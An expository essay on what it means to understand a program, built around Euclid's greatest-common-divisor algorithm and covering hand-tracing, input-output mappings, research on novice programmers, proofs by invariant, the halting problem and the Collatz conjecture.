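# What it means to understand a program

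## What is there to understand about a program?

A program is a text of instructions, in a definite language, that a machine or a person can carry out. People who write, check or depend on programs often say that they understand one, but they can mean different things. They may mean that they can follow the instructions line by line, that they know what answer will come out, or that they can explain why the program works. A person can have one of these without the others, as a small example more than two thousand years old will show. Whether any of them, alone or together, amounts to understanding the program is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science.

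### Euclid's method, step by step

The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. For 24 and 15 it is 3. Euclid gave a method for finding it in the *Elements*, around 300 BC, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth restates the method in three steps in InformIT's extract from *The Art of Computer Programming*. Divide the first number, m, by the second, n, and let r be the remainder. If r is zero, stop: n is the answer. Otherwise put n in the place of m, put r in the place of n, and start again. In the programming language Python this comes out as follows, where `m % n` stands for the remainder that m leaves on division by n:

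```
def gcd(m, n):
    while True:
        r = m % n
        if r == 0:
            return n
        m = n
        n = r
```

Tracing a program means carrying it out by hand on a given input and writing down each step and each value that changes. For the inputs 24 and 15, the trace has four rounds.

| Round | m | n | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

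In round four the remainder is 0, so the program stops and returns the current n, which is 3. A reader can follow these steps without mathematical insight by knowing what each instruction means and keeping track of their place. Knuth still tells readers to work through an example of every algorithm with pencil and paper as soon as they meet it, and he thinks other ways of getting to know an algorithm mostly fail.

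An algorithm is the method a program follows, rather than the program's text. The computer scientist Robert W. Floyd (1983), in his programming course notes *Algorithms*, describes it as the idea of a method of computation, which people can translate between languages as they can other ideas. Knuth adds the conditions that an algorithm takes inputs from a specified set, gives at least one output, and ends after finitely many steps, each precise and basic enough for someone to do exactly with pencil and paper. Euclid's method ends because each remainder is smaller than the divisor, and positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking for ever.

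The difference between a program's text and its method is familiar from any programming class. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who teaches one algorithm and sends the students home to program it. If the students don't copy from each other, they hand in many different programs that all implement the same algorithm. Some students use other names for the variables m and n, and some write in another language.

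### One mapping, several algorithms

A program also has an input-output mapping, which pairs each possible input with the program's result, regardless of how the program computes it. The mapping of the program above pairs (24, 15) with 3, (11, 3) with 1, (1,000,000, 1) with 1, and so on without end. Mathematicians call such a mapping a function. In Yanofsky's account, many programs can implement the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Two more programs for the greatest common divisor illustrate the latter.

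One of them uses only subtraction, repeatedly taking the smaller number from the larger until one of the two is zero, and then returns the other. If the numbers are equal, it takes either from the other. From (24, 15) it goes to (9, 15), (9, 6), (3, 6), (3, 3) and (0, 3), and returns 3 after five subtractions. This is closer to what Euclid wrote. The text of Book VII, in Clark University's *Proposition 2*, has the smaller number "being continually subtracted from the greater", and the commentary there notes that a division leaves the same remainder as the run of subtractions it replaces. The quotient is the number of subtractions in that run, so the total number of subtractions is the sum of the quotients, which for 24 and 15 are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The pair (11, 3), which *Bias in the number of steps in the Euclidean algorithm* traces in six subtractions, has the quotients 3, 1 and 2.

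The other program has hardly any idea behind it. It starts at the smaller of the two numbers, counts down, and stops at the first number that divides both. Given 24 and 15, it tries 15, 14, 13 and so on. It rejects 12, which divides only 24, and 5, which divides only 15, and stops at 3, its thirteenth candidate.

All three programs give the same answer on every pair of positive whole numbers. The work they do is another matter:

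| Input | Answer | Divisions (remainder version) | Subtractions (subtraction version) | Candidates tried (divisor search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 15) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| (1,000,000, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| (1,000,000, 999,999) | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

On (1,000,000, 1) the remainder version finishes after one division, while the subtraction version takes away 1 a million times. The divisor search happens to do well on that input because it starts at 1, but it does very badly on the next. Someone who knew the entire mapping, every pair with its answer, still couldn't tell which of the three programs was running. Running times would help, but they are not part of the mapping. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives a more drastic example, the problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network. A fast method and a brute-force search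 through all the possibilities have identical mappings here too, and the paper rejects sameness of mapping as far too coarse a test for sameness of algorithm.

Finding a better test is harder. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in an earlier paper also titled *When are two algorithms the same?*, compare the remainder and subtraction versions of Euclid's method and find that reasonable people can disagree about whether they are the same algorithm. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide could carry it out, so perhaps they are two algorithms. But most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm", and they usually give the remainder version under that name, although Euclid gave the subtraction version.

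Another version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. On (24, 15), the ordinary version first produces 9, but this one produces 6, because the multiple of 15 nearest to 24 is 30. It then produces 3 and 0, finishing in three rounds. People call this version Euclid's algorithm too.

Blass and colleagues conclude that no single relation of sameness works, because whether two algorithms count as the same depends on what someone wants them for. A person who has to run an algorithm cares about time and memory, while a mathematician who uses it in a proof cares about the idea. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, arrives at a one-way relation instead. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, since repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder, but a program that implements the remainder version may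 find remainders another way.

I think "she understands the algorithm" is incomplete until we know how finely the speaker distinguishes algorithms. When the question is about understanding, it seems right to count the remainder and subtraction versions as two algorithms, because someone who could not tell a program that takes one step from a program that takes a million would be missing something about both.

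### What the program should do, and what it is for

A specification states what a program is supposed to do, independently of the program's text. All three programs have the same specification: given two positive whole numbers, return the largest whole number that divides both. For a correct program, the specification agrees with a description of the mapping. The two differ in what people revise when there is a mismatch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains this with an idea of Turner's. People revise a model if it does not match the system it describes, but when a program does not match its specification, they normally revise the program.

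If the last two lines of the Python text above are swapped, n takes the value of r before m takes the value of n. Knuth warns against this order because it overwrites the old value of n before it has been copied. On (24, 15) the first remainder is 9, both variables become 9, the next remainder is 0, and the program returns 9, which divides neither 24 nor 15. The altered text is still a program that one can trace, with a mapping like any other, and it is wrong only by the standard of the specification.

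Another thing to understand about a program is its purpose, which is what someone wants the result for. One person runs Euclid's program to reduce the fraction 15/24 to 5/8, dividing top and bottom by 3. Another wants to find the largest square tile that will cover a floor of 24 by 15 units without cutting. Both run the same program, and nothing in its text refers to fractions or floors.

The encyclopedia's entry describes a program at six levels: intention (its term for purpose), specification, algorithm, program text, machine code and the running machine. Each level can be realised in several ways at the level below and is the standard of correctness for it, so a specification can itself be at fault. A program could meet the earlier specification perfectly and still fail someone who needs to reduce −15/24, because that specification covers only positive numbers. Knuth notes that there is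 no general agreement on what "remainder" means outside them.

### Three candidate answers

With these terms in hand, the everyday senses of "understanding a program" become three claims that one can test.

One claim is that understanding a program means being able to trace it. Knuth's advice supports this, as does the fact that the text contains every instruction the machine will follow. But there is an old reason to doubt it. Before there were computers, huge teams of clerks calculated tables of logarithms and data for aiming artillery. The textbook draft *Algorithms* (1987) says that probably few of them understood the reasons for the algorithms they used. This is a guess, but the situation is familiar from school arithmetic.

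A rival claim is that understanding a program means knowing its mapping from inputs to outputs. This may be all that matters to someone who only uses the program, and they could know it without reading any of the program's text. But as the example of the million subtractions shows, someone can know the mapping without knowing which algorithm the program uses.

The remaining candidate is an explanation of why the program's steps produce its results, including what would happen if a step or an input were different. For Euclid's method, the main part of this explanation is short. The numbers change from row to row in the trace of (24, 15), but the common divisors of m and n are 1 and 3 in every row. In the last row n divides m, so n is the greatest of them. The 1987 draft calls this unchanging set the key to understanding the algorithm, and a few lines of algebra show that the set stays the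 same for any input. The same explanation covers the version with exchanged lines, which goes wrong because it replaces (24, 15) with (9, 9), whose common divisors are 1, 3 and 9.

Philosophers similarly distinguish understanding something from knowing facts about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), knowledge can be easy to get and isolated. Someone who knows almost nothing about rain can tell that it is raining by glancing out of the window. Understanding typically seems harder to get, and the parts of what one understands are connected. On several accounts, a person who understands something can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others, as a good mechanic can with an engine. Knowing the cause of something may not be enough to understand why it happened. In an example of Bradford Skow's, someone knows that the litmus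 paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because they have no idea how acid does that. Other philosophers answer that there is some understanding in such cases, but not much. A person who has heard that Euclid's program returned 3 "because 3 was the last remainder above zero" is in a similar position, since this reason is true but doesn't explain why that remainder should divide 24.

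If a little understanding is still understanding, then understanding comes in degrees. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) proposes a five-level scale for understanding algorithms. With Euclid's method as the example, the first level is computing gcd(24, 15), the second is showing every step for a larger pair, and the third is writing the code. The fourth is finding an input with a given property, or giving an explanation suited to a particular listener. The fifth is working out what would change if the algorithm or the input were altered.

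Reid and Vempala asked students questions of these kinds about Euclid's method or a harder algorithm for flows through a network. The students had said that they understood the algorithm they were asked about. The average score fell with each successive question, and doctoral students did clearly better than undergraduates only on the last two. This is modest evidence, since the analysis included 23 students. The falling scores mainly show that the questions get harder, and they could get harder without all measuring the same thing. Still, it is suggestive that the clear difference between the two groups appears only after the third level, because Reid and Vempala remark that a hard-coded script could pass the first three.

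## Is it enough to be able to follow every step?

In an undated blog post, *Cognitive load theory, my first postulate, and education*, computer science teacher Luther Tychonievich argues against defining understanding a program as being able to trace it. His argument is that this definition would make understanding easy to teach.

### An hour's lesson in tracing

The argument concerns machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly. Each of them does something very small, such as copying a number from one place to another, adding two numbers, or jumping to a different instruction if a number is zero. There are three premises:

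1. Within an hour, Tychonievich can teach almost anyone who has patience and solid arithmetic to take a piece of machine code and work out exactly what it does on any input.
2. If being able to trace a program were enough to understand it, the pupil would now understand every program in machine code, including those that nobody has written yet.
3. The pupil does not understand them all.

It follows that being able to trace a program is not enough to understand it.

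The claim about the hour's lesson holds only if the pupil has enough time. A pupil who followed one instruction a second would need almost 32 years for a billion instructions, which a modern processor gets through in a second or less. But the lesson does apply to every program, for a reason that Tychonievich gives in an earlier post, *Most algorithms are outside the scope of Computer Science*. According to the Church–Turing thesis, one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step method of calculation. Whoever learns how that machine works can follow every program, but the thesis doesn't provide a similar recipe for understanding them all.

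That the pupil doesn't understand them all is an appeal to common sense. Tychonievich considers several definitions of understanding and does not settle on one. A short program, with deliberately unhelpful names, makes the point without a definition:

```
def f(a, b):
    t = 0
    while a > 0:
        if a % 2 == 1:
            t = t + b
        a = a // 2
        b = b * 2
    return t
```

The condition `a % 2 == 1` holds when a is odd, and `a // 2` halves a and drops any fraction. For the inputs 13 and 12 the trace has four rounds:

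| Round | a | b | t after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 96 | 156 |

A reader can check every row without noticing that 156 is 13 times 12 and that the program multiplies. A reader who does notice may still not know why it works. It works because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, and the rounds in which a is odd add one, four and eight twelves to the total.

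Even if the pupil had actually traced all those programs, rather than only being able to, they might still not understand them. Tychonievich compares programs to mazes. Almost anyone can check whether a series of left turns, right turns and straight stretches leads to the exit. With enough time, they can also find out whether the maze has paths that loop or parts that no path reaches. According to Tychonievich, they still don't understand the maze, however many routes they have checked, because the whole maze doesn't fit in their head. This claim rests on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a few ideas in working memory at once.

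Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the multiplying program is only eight lines long, and a person could learn it by heart without knowing that it multiplies. A more general reason is that the steps of an algorithm are, as Knuth requires, so precise and basic that the person carrying them out never needs to know what they are for.

### The calculators at Los Alamos

People have often worked in that position. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, a group used desk calculators to do arithmetic from written sheets. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives a simple example, averaging two numbers. One row of the sheet gave the location of a, another gave the location of b, a third gave the instruction to add them, and a fourth gave the instruction to divide by 2.

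In 1944 the laboratory also ordered IBM machines that read and punched cards. Before they arrived, the physicist Richard Feynman and others tested the program by having a roomful of women work through it on calculators. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that each woman did one operation; one, for example, only cubed the number on a card and passed it on. Together the women carried out the whole program, but none of them needed to follow more than one step.

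These people were capable of understanding more, but they lacked information. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, found from interviews that many of the early volunteers had degrees in mathematics or science, or other relevant training. In an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one person who did calculations there remembered knowing that the work had to do with the war and involved a lot of mathematics, and not asking questions.

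Feynman later took charge of the IBM group. The Army had staffed it with young men who had engineering ability, told them nothing, and had them punch cards with numbers they did not understand. Feynman got special permission to give them a lecture on what they were calculating, and he calls the result a "complete transformation". The group had finished three problems in the nine months before the lecture, and it finished nine in the three months after. Archer's figures are slightly different, with less than one problem a month before the lecture and twelve in the four months from April to July 1945, but they also show a final rate of about three a month.

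Other things changed too, so understanding may not account for all of the gain. According to Archer, a major part of it came from running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours, so that fewer machines stood idle. By Feynman's account, the previous head of the group had stopped supervising anyone. People who have just learned that they are helping to win a war may also work harder without understanding the calculation any better.

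The way the staff handled mistakes is better evidence. Each problem was a deck of perhaps 50 cards that went repeatedly through a cycle of machines. In Feynman's example, a mistake at card 39 first affects cards 37 to 39, and on the next cycle cards 36 to 40. The group used to go back and redo the work. Now they took about ten cards from around the mistake and ran this small deck through quickly to get the right numbers, while the full deck kept going. To do this they had to know which results depended on which others, and they couldn't learn this from any single instruction. They could perhaps have worked it out from the steps alone, but the lecture also taught them that a higher pressure in the results meant a bigger release of energy.

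### Not understanding Chinese

The philosopher John Searle described the best-known case of following rules without understanding in a 1980 article, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with English rules for which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those that come in. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. To the people outside, the characters going in are questions, and those coming out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle follows the rules perfectly but doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer could not come to understand Chinese just by running these rules as a program.

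Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese. This dispute is about whether running a program can amount to understanding a language, which is a separate question from whether the person running the program understands *the program*.

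A native speaker outside the room understands the Chinese but may know nothing about the rules. A programmer who reads no Chinese can understand a program that sorts Chinese words by the code numbers of their characters. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not by itself show that he fails to understand the program.

He probably does fail to understand the program, but the evidence is that he could not say why its rules turn questions into sensible answers, or which rule to change if the answers about the weather started going wrong. It is hard to separate understanding this particular program from understanding Chinese, because its specification is to give sensible answers in Chinese, and nobody could explain how the rules do that without knowing what at least some of the characters mean. The card operators at Los Alamos also did not know what their symbols stood for, but they were better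 off, because the way a mistake spreads through a deck depends on the arithmetic, which can be studied without knowing that the numbers are pressures.

### Beginners who trace but don't explain

Thought experiments and wartime memories are thin evidence about ordinary programs. Teachers of programming have tested the same gap in exams, often with a question of this kind:

```
def check(numbers):
    ok = True
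    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] > numbers[i + 1]:
            ok = False
    return ok
```

The loop compares each number in a list with the next one. Given 2, 5, 3, 9, it finds that 5 is greater than 3 and returns `False`. So the program checks whether the list is sorted.

Lister, Simon and colleagues (2006), in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave 108 students a version of this code in the final exam of their first programming course and asked them to explain "in plain English" what it did. They graded the answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general scheme for rating how well an answer connects the parts of a problem. Half of the students gave a multistructural answer, which describes the parts, often line by line, without saying what they do together. A third of the students and seven of eight teachers gave a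 relational answer, which states the overall purpose, in this case that the code checks for sorted order.

However, a line-by-line description is a fair response to that question, and some students may have known more than they wrote. Lister and colleagues point out that the teachers had read the same wording. *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers*, a later analysis of 120 exam scripts, reports that many students still described the code piece by piece when the instruction was less ambiguous. But when Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009), in *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills*, told students to say what the function would be used for and not how it worked, 71% recognised that it checked for sorted order. Those students had all done well on simpler questions, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier third, but the wording probably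 accounts for some of the difference.

The 2009 exam also shows how the same students did at both skills. It had three tracing questions and four functions to explain. One tracing question used a function that keeps subtracting one number from another until what is left is smaller, which is how the subtraction version of Euclid's method finds a remainder. For 8 and 3, 92% of the 146 students correctly gave 2. Leaving out the nine who scored zero on either skill, the results were as follows:

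| | Explained 1 or 2 functions | Explained 3 or 4 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Traced 2 or 3 correctly | 24 students | 98 students |
| Traced 1 correctly | 10 students | 5 students |

Of the 122 students who traced well, one in five could explain no more than half of the functions. These look like the people Tychonievich has in mind. But the students did not explain the same functions they traced, so a student who could not explain a function might not have been able to trace it either.

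In 2006, Lister and colleagues revisited an older question that allows tracing and explaining to be compared on the same code. The code counts the numbers that two sorted lists have in common, working backwards from the end. The lists are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, but the loop stops before it compares the first positions, so the count is 2 instead of 3. Of 615 students in seven countries, 65% answered correctly. When researchers asked 35 students to think aloud while answering such questions, most worked through this code by hand, and few showed any sign of realising what it counted. They may have realised it without saying so, but several teachers who thought aloud over the same code did say what it counted.

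Even a correct output is only modest evidence that someone has followed the steps properly. Hassan and Zilles (2022), in *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, observed students who misread the code but happened to get the right answer. None of them corrected the misreading, whichever tool they had for running the code.

### Is tracing at least necessary?

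A defender of tracing can accept all this and still say that understanding begins with tracing. In *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, Lister (2020) proposes three stages. Novices cannot trace, then can only trace, and only after that begin to reason about code more abstractly. The table roughly fits these stages, since ten of the fifteen weak tracers were also weak at explaining, but the other five explained at least three of the four functions. Lister and colleagues wonder whether these five students made shrewd guesses, and conclude that there is no strict hierarchy of skills.

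The two skills go together. In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed the exams of 38 students. The students averaged 48% on tracing loops and 40% on explaining code, although they were told in the exam that stating the code's purpose would earn more marks. Scores for tracing loops alone accounted for 39% of the variation in marks for writing code, scores for explaining code alone for 31%, and the two together for 46%. The two scores therefore overlap in most of what they predict, but each adds some information that the other lacks.

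With only 38 students, this study could not establish which skill comes first. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, used data from four exams, each taken by more than 600 students. They compared 151 diagrams of how tracing, explaining, writing code and putting jumbled lines in order might predict one another. A simplified version of the 2008 ordering ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams, and the best diagrams were different for every exam. The skills correlated so strongly that the exams could not show which was a prerequisite for which. The design of the exams may have strengthened the correlation, because most of the tracing questions asked for an input that would produce a given output. Finding one takes more than following steps, because the student needs some idea of how the output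 depends on the input.

The correlation between tracing and explaining does not support the claim that tracing is sufficient. We would expect the two to correlate if practice at either skill improved the other, and the correlation is consistent with the finding that one in five traced well but explained badly.

The case that some tracing is necessary is stronger, and the teachers' answers support it. Eight teachers tried the question about the two sorted lists, and five worked out what the code was counting. Two of those five then gave the wrong answer because they missed that the loop stops early. They recognised what such code is normally for without working out what this code did. The same could happen to a mathematician who glances at the version of Euclid's program with two lines swapped, recognises the method and expects 3 where the program returns 9. Someone who cannot follow the steps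 may understand an algorithm very well, but cannot tell from the text whether a program carries it out.

### Tracing a large program

Even if some tracing is necessary, a reader does not have to follow the millions of steps in a large program. The reader can simulate the program at one level of description and ignore how the levels below it work, as one can picture the hands of a clock moving without picturing the gears. Tenenberg makes this argument in *Virtual machines and program comprehension* against the psychologist Nancy Pennington, who studied how programmers read code. Pennington held that mental simulation, or tracing in one's head, does not scale up to large programs, which Tenenberg calls a fallacy.

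A program that reduces 15/24 to 5/8, for example, has three steps at its own level. It finds the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15, divides the top by it, and divides the bottom by it. A reader can trace these steps without tracing the four divisions used in the first. Tenenberg's own example is a program of about 50 lines that explores a network using a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the item it added last. The code that implements the network and the stack makes the full program far longer, but a reader can easily simulate the 50 lines without it.

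Programmers do seem to read this way. Tenenberg cites an experiment by Koenemann and Robertson in which twelve people had to modify a program of 636 lines and 39 functions. A quarter of the functions were not read by any of them. Many of these did something obvious, such as finding the larger of two numbers, though some were complex and important.

This is a convincing defence of tracing as a method for reading large programs, although Tenenberg relies on examples and other people's experiments. But tracing is still not enough to understand them. To skip the four divisions, the reader must already know that the first step produces the greatest common divisor, and they did not learn that by tracing it. They may have inferred it from the function's name, which is risky because, as Tenenberg acknowledges, people misjudge what code does when they rely on a familiar name.

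The method also depends on how the program was written. Tenenberg shows two ways of testing for a win at noughts and crosses. One has separate functions named after rows, columns and diagonals. The other is a single block of loops with variables called `rw` and `riw`, and its reader has little choice but to go through it line by line. Tychonievich's pupil, who has only machine code, is in the same position with every program.

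### If every rule is known

One could still argue that someone who knows every instruction in a program has nothing left to understand, because the program consists of its instructions and they determine what it does on every input. On this view, summaries and explanations only help people with limited memory and time, and a mind that could trace the program fast enough would not need them.

The instructions determine everything the program does, but a person can know them without knowing all that follows from them. The multiplying program gave 156 for 13 and 12. For 12 and 13, the values of a and b run through different pairs (12 and 13, 6 and 26, 3 and 52, 1 and 104), and the total is 52 + 104, which is again 156. Anyone who understands that the program multiplies, and why, can say at once that swapping the inputs never changes the result for positive whole numbers. Tracing can check only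 one pair at a time, and there are infinitely many pairs. A fast enough tracer could check them all only if the inputs had an upper limit, and would then know the program's result for every input up to that limit.

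## Must one know what the program does on every input?

Someone could know a program's result for every input in two very different ways. They could have a table that lists each input with its result. Or they could have a general statement, such as "it returns the greatest common divisor", and a proof that the statement holds for every input.

### Filling in the table

Exhaustive testing means running a program on every possible input and checking each result. Computers often store a number in 32 bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are 2³² such numbers, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion runs a second, testing a program whose input is one such number would take about four seconds. Euclid's program takes two such numbers, so it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 585 years.

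With a single input, such tests are practical and would catch real mistakes. *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (Dawson, 2014) describes a published function for rounding numbers up that was advertised as fast and correct but gave the wrong answer for many numbers, including 1. A billion runs a second is optimistic, though. According to a comment in Oil Shell's source code, one test of all 32-bit numbers took 12 minutes when the programmer did not split up the work. At that rate, testing all pairs would take about 98,000 years.

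In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did a similar calculation for a machine at the university in Eindhoven, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such numbers, and the machine did about 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, so testing every pair would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would now take about seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all pairs of those at that rate would take about 10²² years.

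A multiplication circuit performs only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra (1970) argues in *Notes on Structured Programming* that it must still get all of them right, because people don't know in advance which ones they will ask for, and a programmer who writes "the product of x and y" is not thinking of particular numbers. Testing a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Large programs also need very reliable parts. If each of 1,000 parts independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. Dijkstra concludes that we have to look inside the mechanism and show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

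Dijkstra's best-known remark on the subject, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input proves a program correct if there are finitely many, and that testing only some inputs proves it correct for those. For example, a program that works with dates could be tested on every date within 10,000 years of today, which is only about 7.3 million dates.

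Even a complete table of results for Euclid's program on 32-bit numbers would leave a lot out. Someone with the table could look up the result for any pair, but might not notice that the results were greatest common divisors. They also wouldn't know what the program does with numbers too large for the table.

### One proof for every pair

A proof can cover all pairs at once. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For Euclid's program, the invariant is that the greatest common divisor of the current m and n is the same as that of the two original inputs. To show that a round preserves it, let q be the quotient when m is divided by n, and r the remainder:

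1. By the definition of division, m = q × n + r, and r is smaller than n.
2. Any number that divides both m and n also divides r, because r = m − q × n.
3. Any number that divides both n and r also divides m, because m = q × n + r.
4. So m and n have exactly the same common divisors as n and r, and therefore the same greatest one.

Mathematicians usually write this as gcd(m, n) = gcd(n, m mod n), where "m mod n" is the remainder r when m is divided by n. Each round replaces m and n with n and r, so the greatest common divisor never changes. When r is zero, n divides m, so n is the greatest common divisor of the current pair and therefore of the inputs. The program then returns n.

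The program also has to stop, and it does because, as before, the remainders cannot keep shrinking for ever.

The proof can also show how fast the program is. If m is at least as large as n, the remainder is less than half of m. If n is at most half of m, this holds because the remainder is smaller than n. If n is more than half of m, it goes into m only once and leaves m − n, which is less than half of m. The remainder takes the place of m two rounds later, so m more than halves every two rounds. For 32-bit numbers, the program therefore never needs more than 65 rounds, including one to swap the inputs if the smaller comes first. A table of results would not contain this information.

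The multiplying program that turned 13 and 12 into 156 also has an invariant, a × b + t. It starts as 13 × 12 + 0. After the first round it is 6 × 24 + 12, then 3 × 48 + 12, then 1 × 96 + 60, and each of these equals 156. When a reaches zero, only t is left, so t must be the product.

Dijkstra's own example computes a remainder, which Euclid's program treats as a single step. To divide 100 by 7, it doubles 7 until it passes 100, giving 14, 28, 56 and 112. It then halves back down to 7, subtracting each number that fits into what is left of the 100. It subtracts 56, 28 and 14, leaving 2, which is too small to subtract 7 from. After each halving step, what is left is smaller than the current number and differs from 100 by a multiple of 7. At the end the current number is 7, so what is left is the remainder. Someone who has proved this once can use "the remainder" in Euclid's program without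 thinking again about the doubling and halving. Dijkstra compares this to using a theorem without going back over its proof.

### What no general method can do

No program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program ever stops on a given input. This question is called the halting problem, and the result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

The proof is short. Suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns `True` if program p stops on input x, and `False` if it runs for ever. Then anyone could write this program:

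```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return "done"
```

The instruction `pass` does nothing, so the inner loop runs forever. The call `halts(p, p)` checks whether `p` halts when its input is its own text. Running a program on its own text is unusual but harmless. For example, a program that counts letters can count the letters in its own text.

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it goes into the endless loop if `halts` returns `True` and stops at once if `halts` returns `False`. Either answer is wrong, so nobody can write a version of `halts` that is always right.

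In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem. It concerns any property of the input-output mapping that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the greatest common divisor of every pair. According to Rice's theorem, no single method can tell for every program whether it has that property. Suppose that there were a method for recognising programs that compute the greatest common divisor. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, one could then apply the method to this program:

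```
def disguised(m, n):
    p(x)
    return gcd(m, n)
```

The program `disguised` runs p on x, ignores the result, and then uses Euclid's method on its own input. It gives the greatest common divisor of every pair if p stops on x, and never gives a result if p runs forever. A method that could always decide whether a program computes greatest common divisors would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for every other property that Rice's theorem covers.

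Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. One can still understand a particular program, as the proof for Euclid's algorithm shows. A method can also work for many programs and give no answer for the rest, and researchers have settled which of the busy beaver machines with five states halt. Rice's theorem doesn't cover some questions, such as whether a program stops on the input 5 within a hundred steps, which one can answer by running the program for a hundred steps.

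The theorems also assume that memory is unlimited. A program with only 64 bits for everything that changes, including its place in the text, has at most 2⁶⁴ states. If it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat forever, so one could find out whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. At a billion steps a second, this might take 585 years.

For any fixed list of axioms from which nobody can prove anything false, some program runs for ever on some input although nobody can prove this from those axioms. Such a program need not look complicated. If the axioms were always enough to prove that a program runs for ever when it does, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up that it never would.

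### Nine lines that nobody has mastered

The following program halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then returns the number of steps.

```
def collatz(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

Starting from 12, the program goes to 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it returns 9, the number of steps. It returns 10 for 26 and 18 for 28, but 111 for 27, after climbing as high as 9,232.

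The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, is that the program stops for every positive whole number. Computers have checked all numbers up to 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 billion trillion, without finding an exception, but the conjecture was still open as of late November 2026. In *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column of 26 November, Evans (2026) counts it among the problems that are easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, has a computer-checked proof from September 2026 of a weaker result. It shows that, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. This is about 34 steps for 26 or 27. Starting from 26 takes far fewer steps than that, and starting from 27 takes more.

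People know quite a lot about this program. An even number becomes smaller in one step. A number of the form 4k + 1, other than 1 itself, becomes smaller in three, because it goes to 12k + 4, 6k + 2 and then 3k + 1. There is also a rough explanation of why the numbers tend to come down. The step after an odd number always gives an even one, and if coin tosses decided how many halvings follow, there would be two on average. Each odd number would then typically be about three quarters of the one before it. But the halvings are not random, and the argument doesn't rule out a loop that never reaches 1.

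If understanding a program required knowing what it does on every input, nobody would understand these nine lines. Suppose someone changes the condition of the loop to `while n != 1 and steps < 1000`. Now the program certainly stops, and it returns the number of steps to 1, or 1,000 if it hasn't reached 1 by then. It would be strange if this change turned a program that nobody understands into one that a beginner understands, since it reveals nothing new about the numbers. It seems better to say that people understand most of the original program, but not why it always stops, if it does.

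The general statement also matters less here than it did for Euclid's program. "It returns the number of steps to 1" mostly repeats the instructions in words, whereas "It returns the greatest common divisor" does not mention rounds or remainders, and anyone can check it for 24 and 15 by listing their divisors. A general statement is worth much more if one can understand it without the program. Even then, it does not provide the individual results. Someone who has proved Euclid's program correct still has to run it, or use another method, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers with a thousand digits each.

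### The same results at a different price

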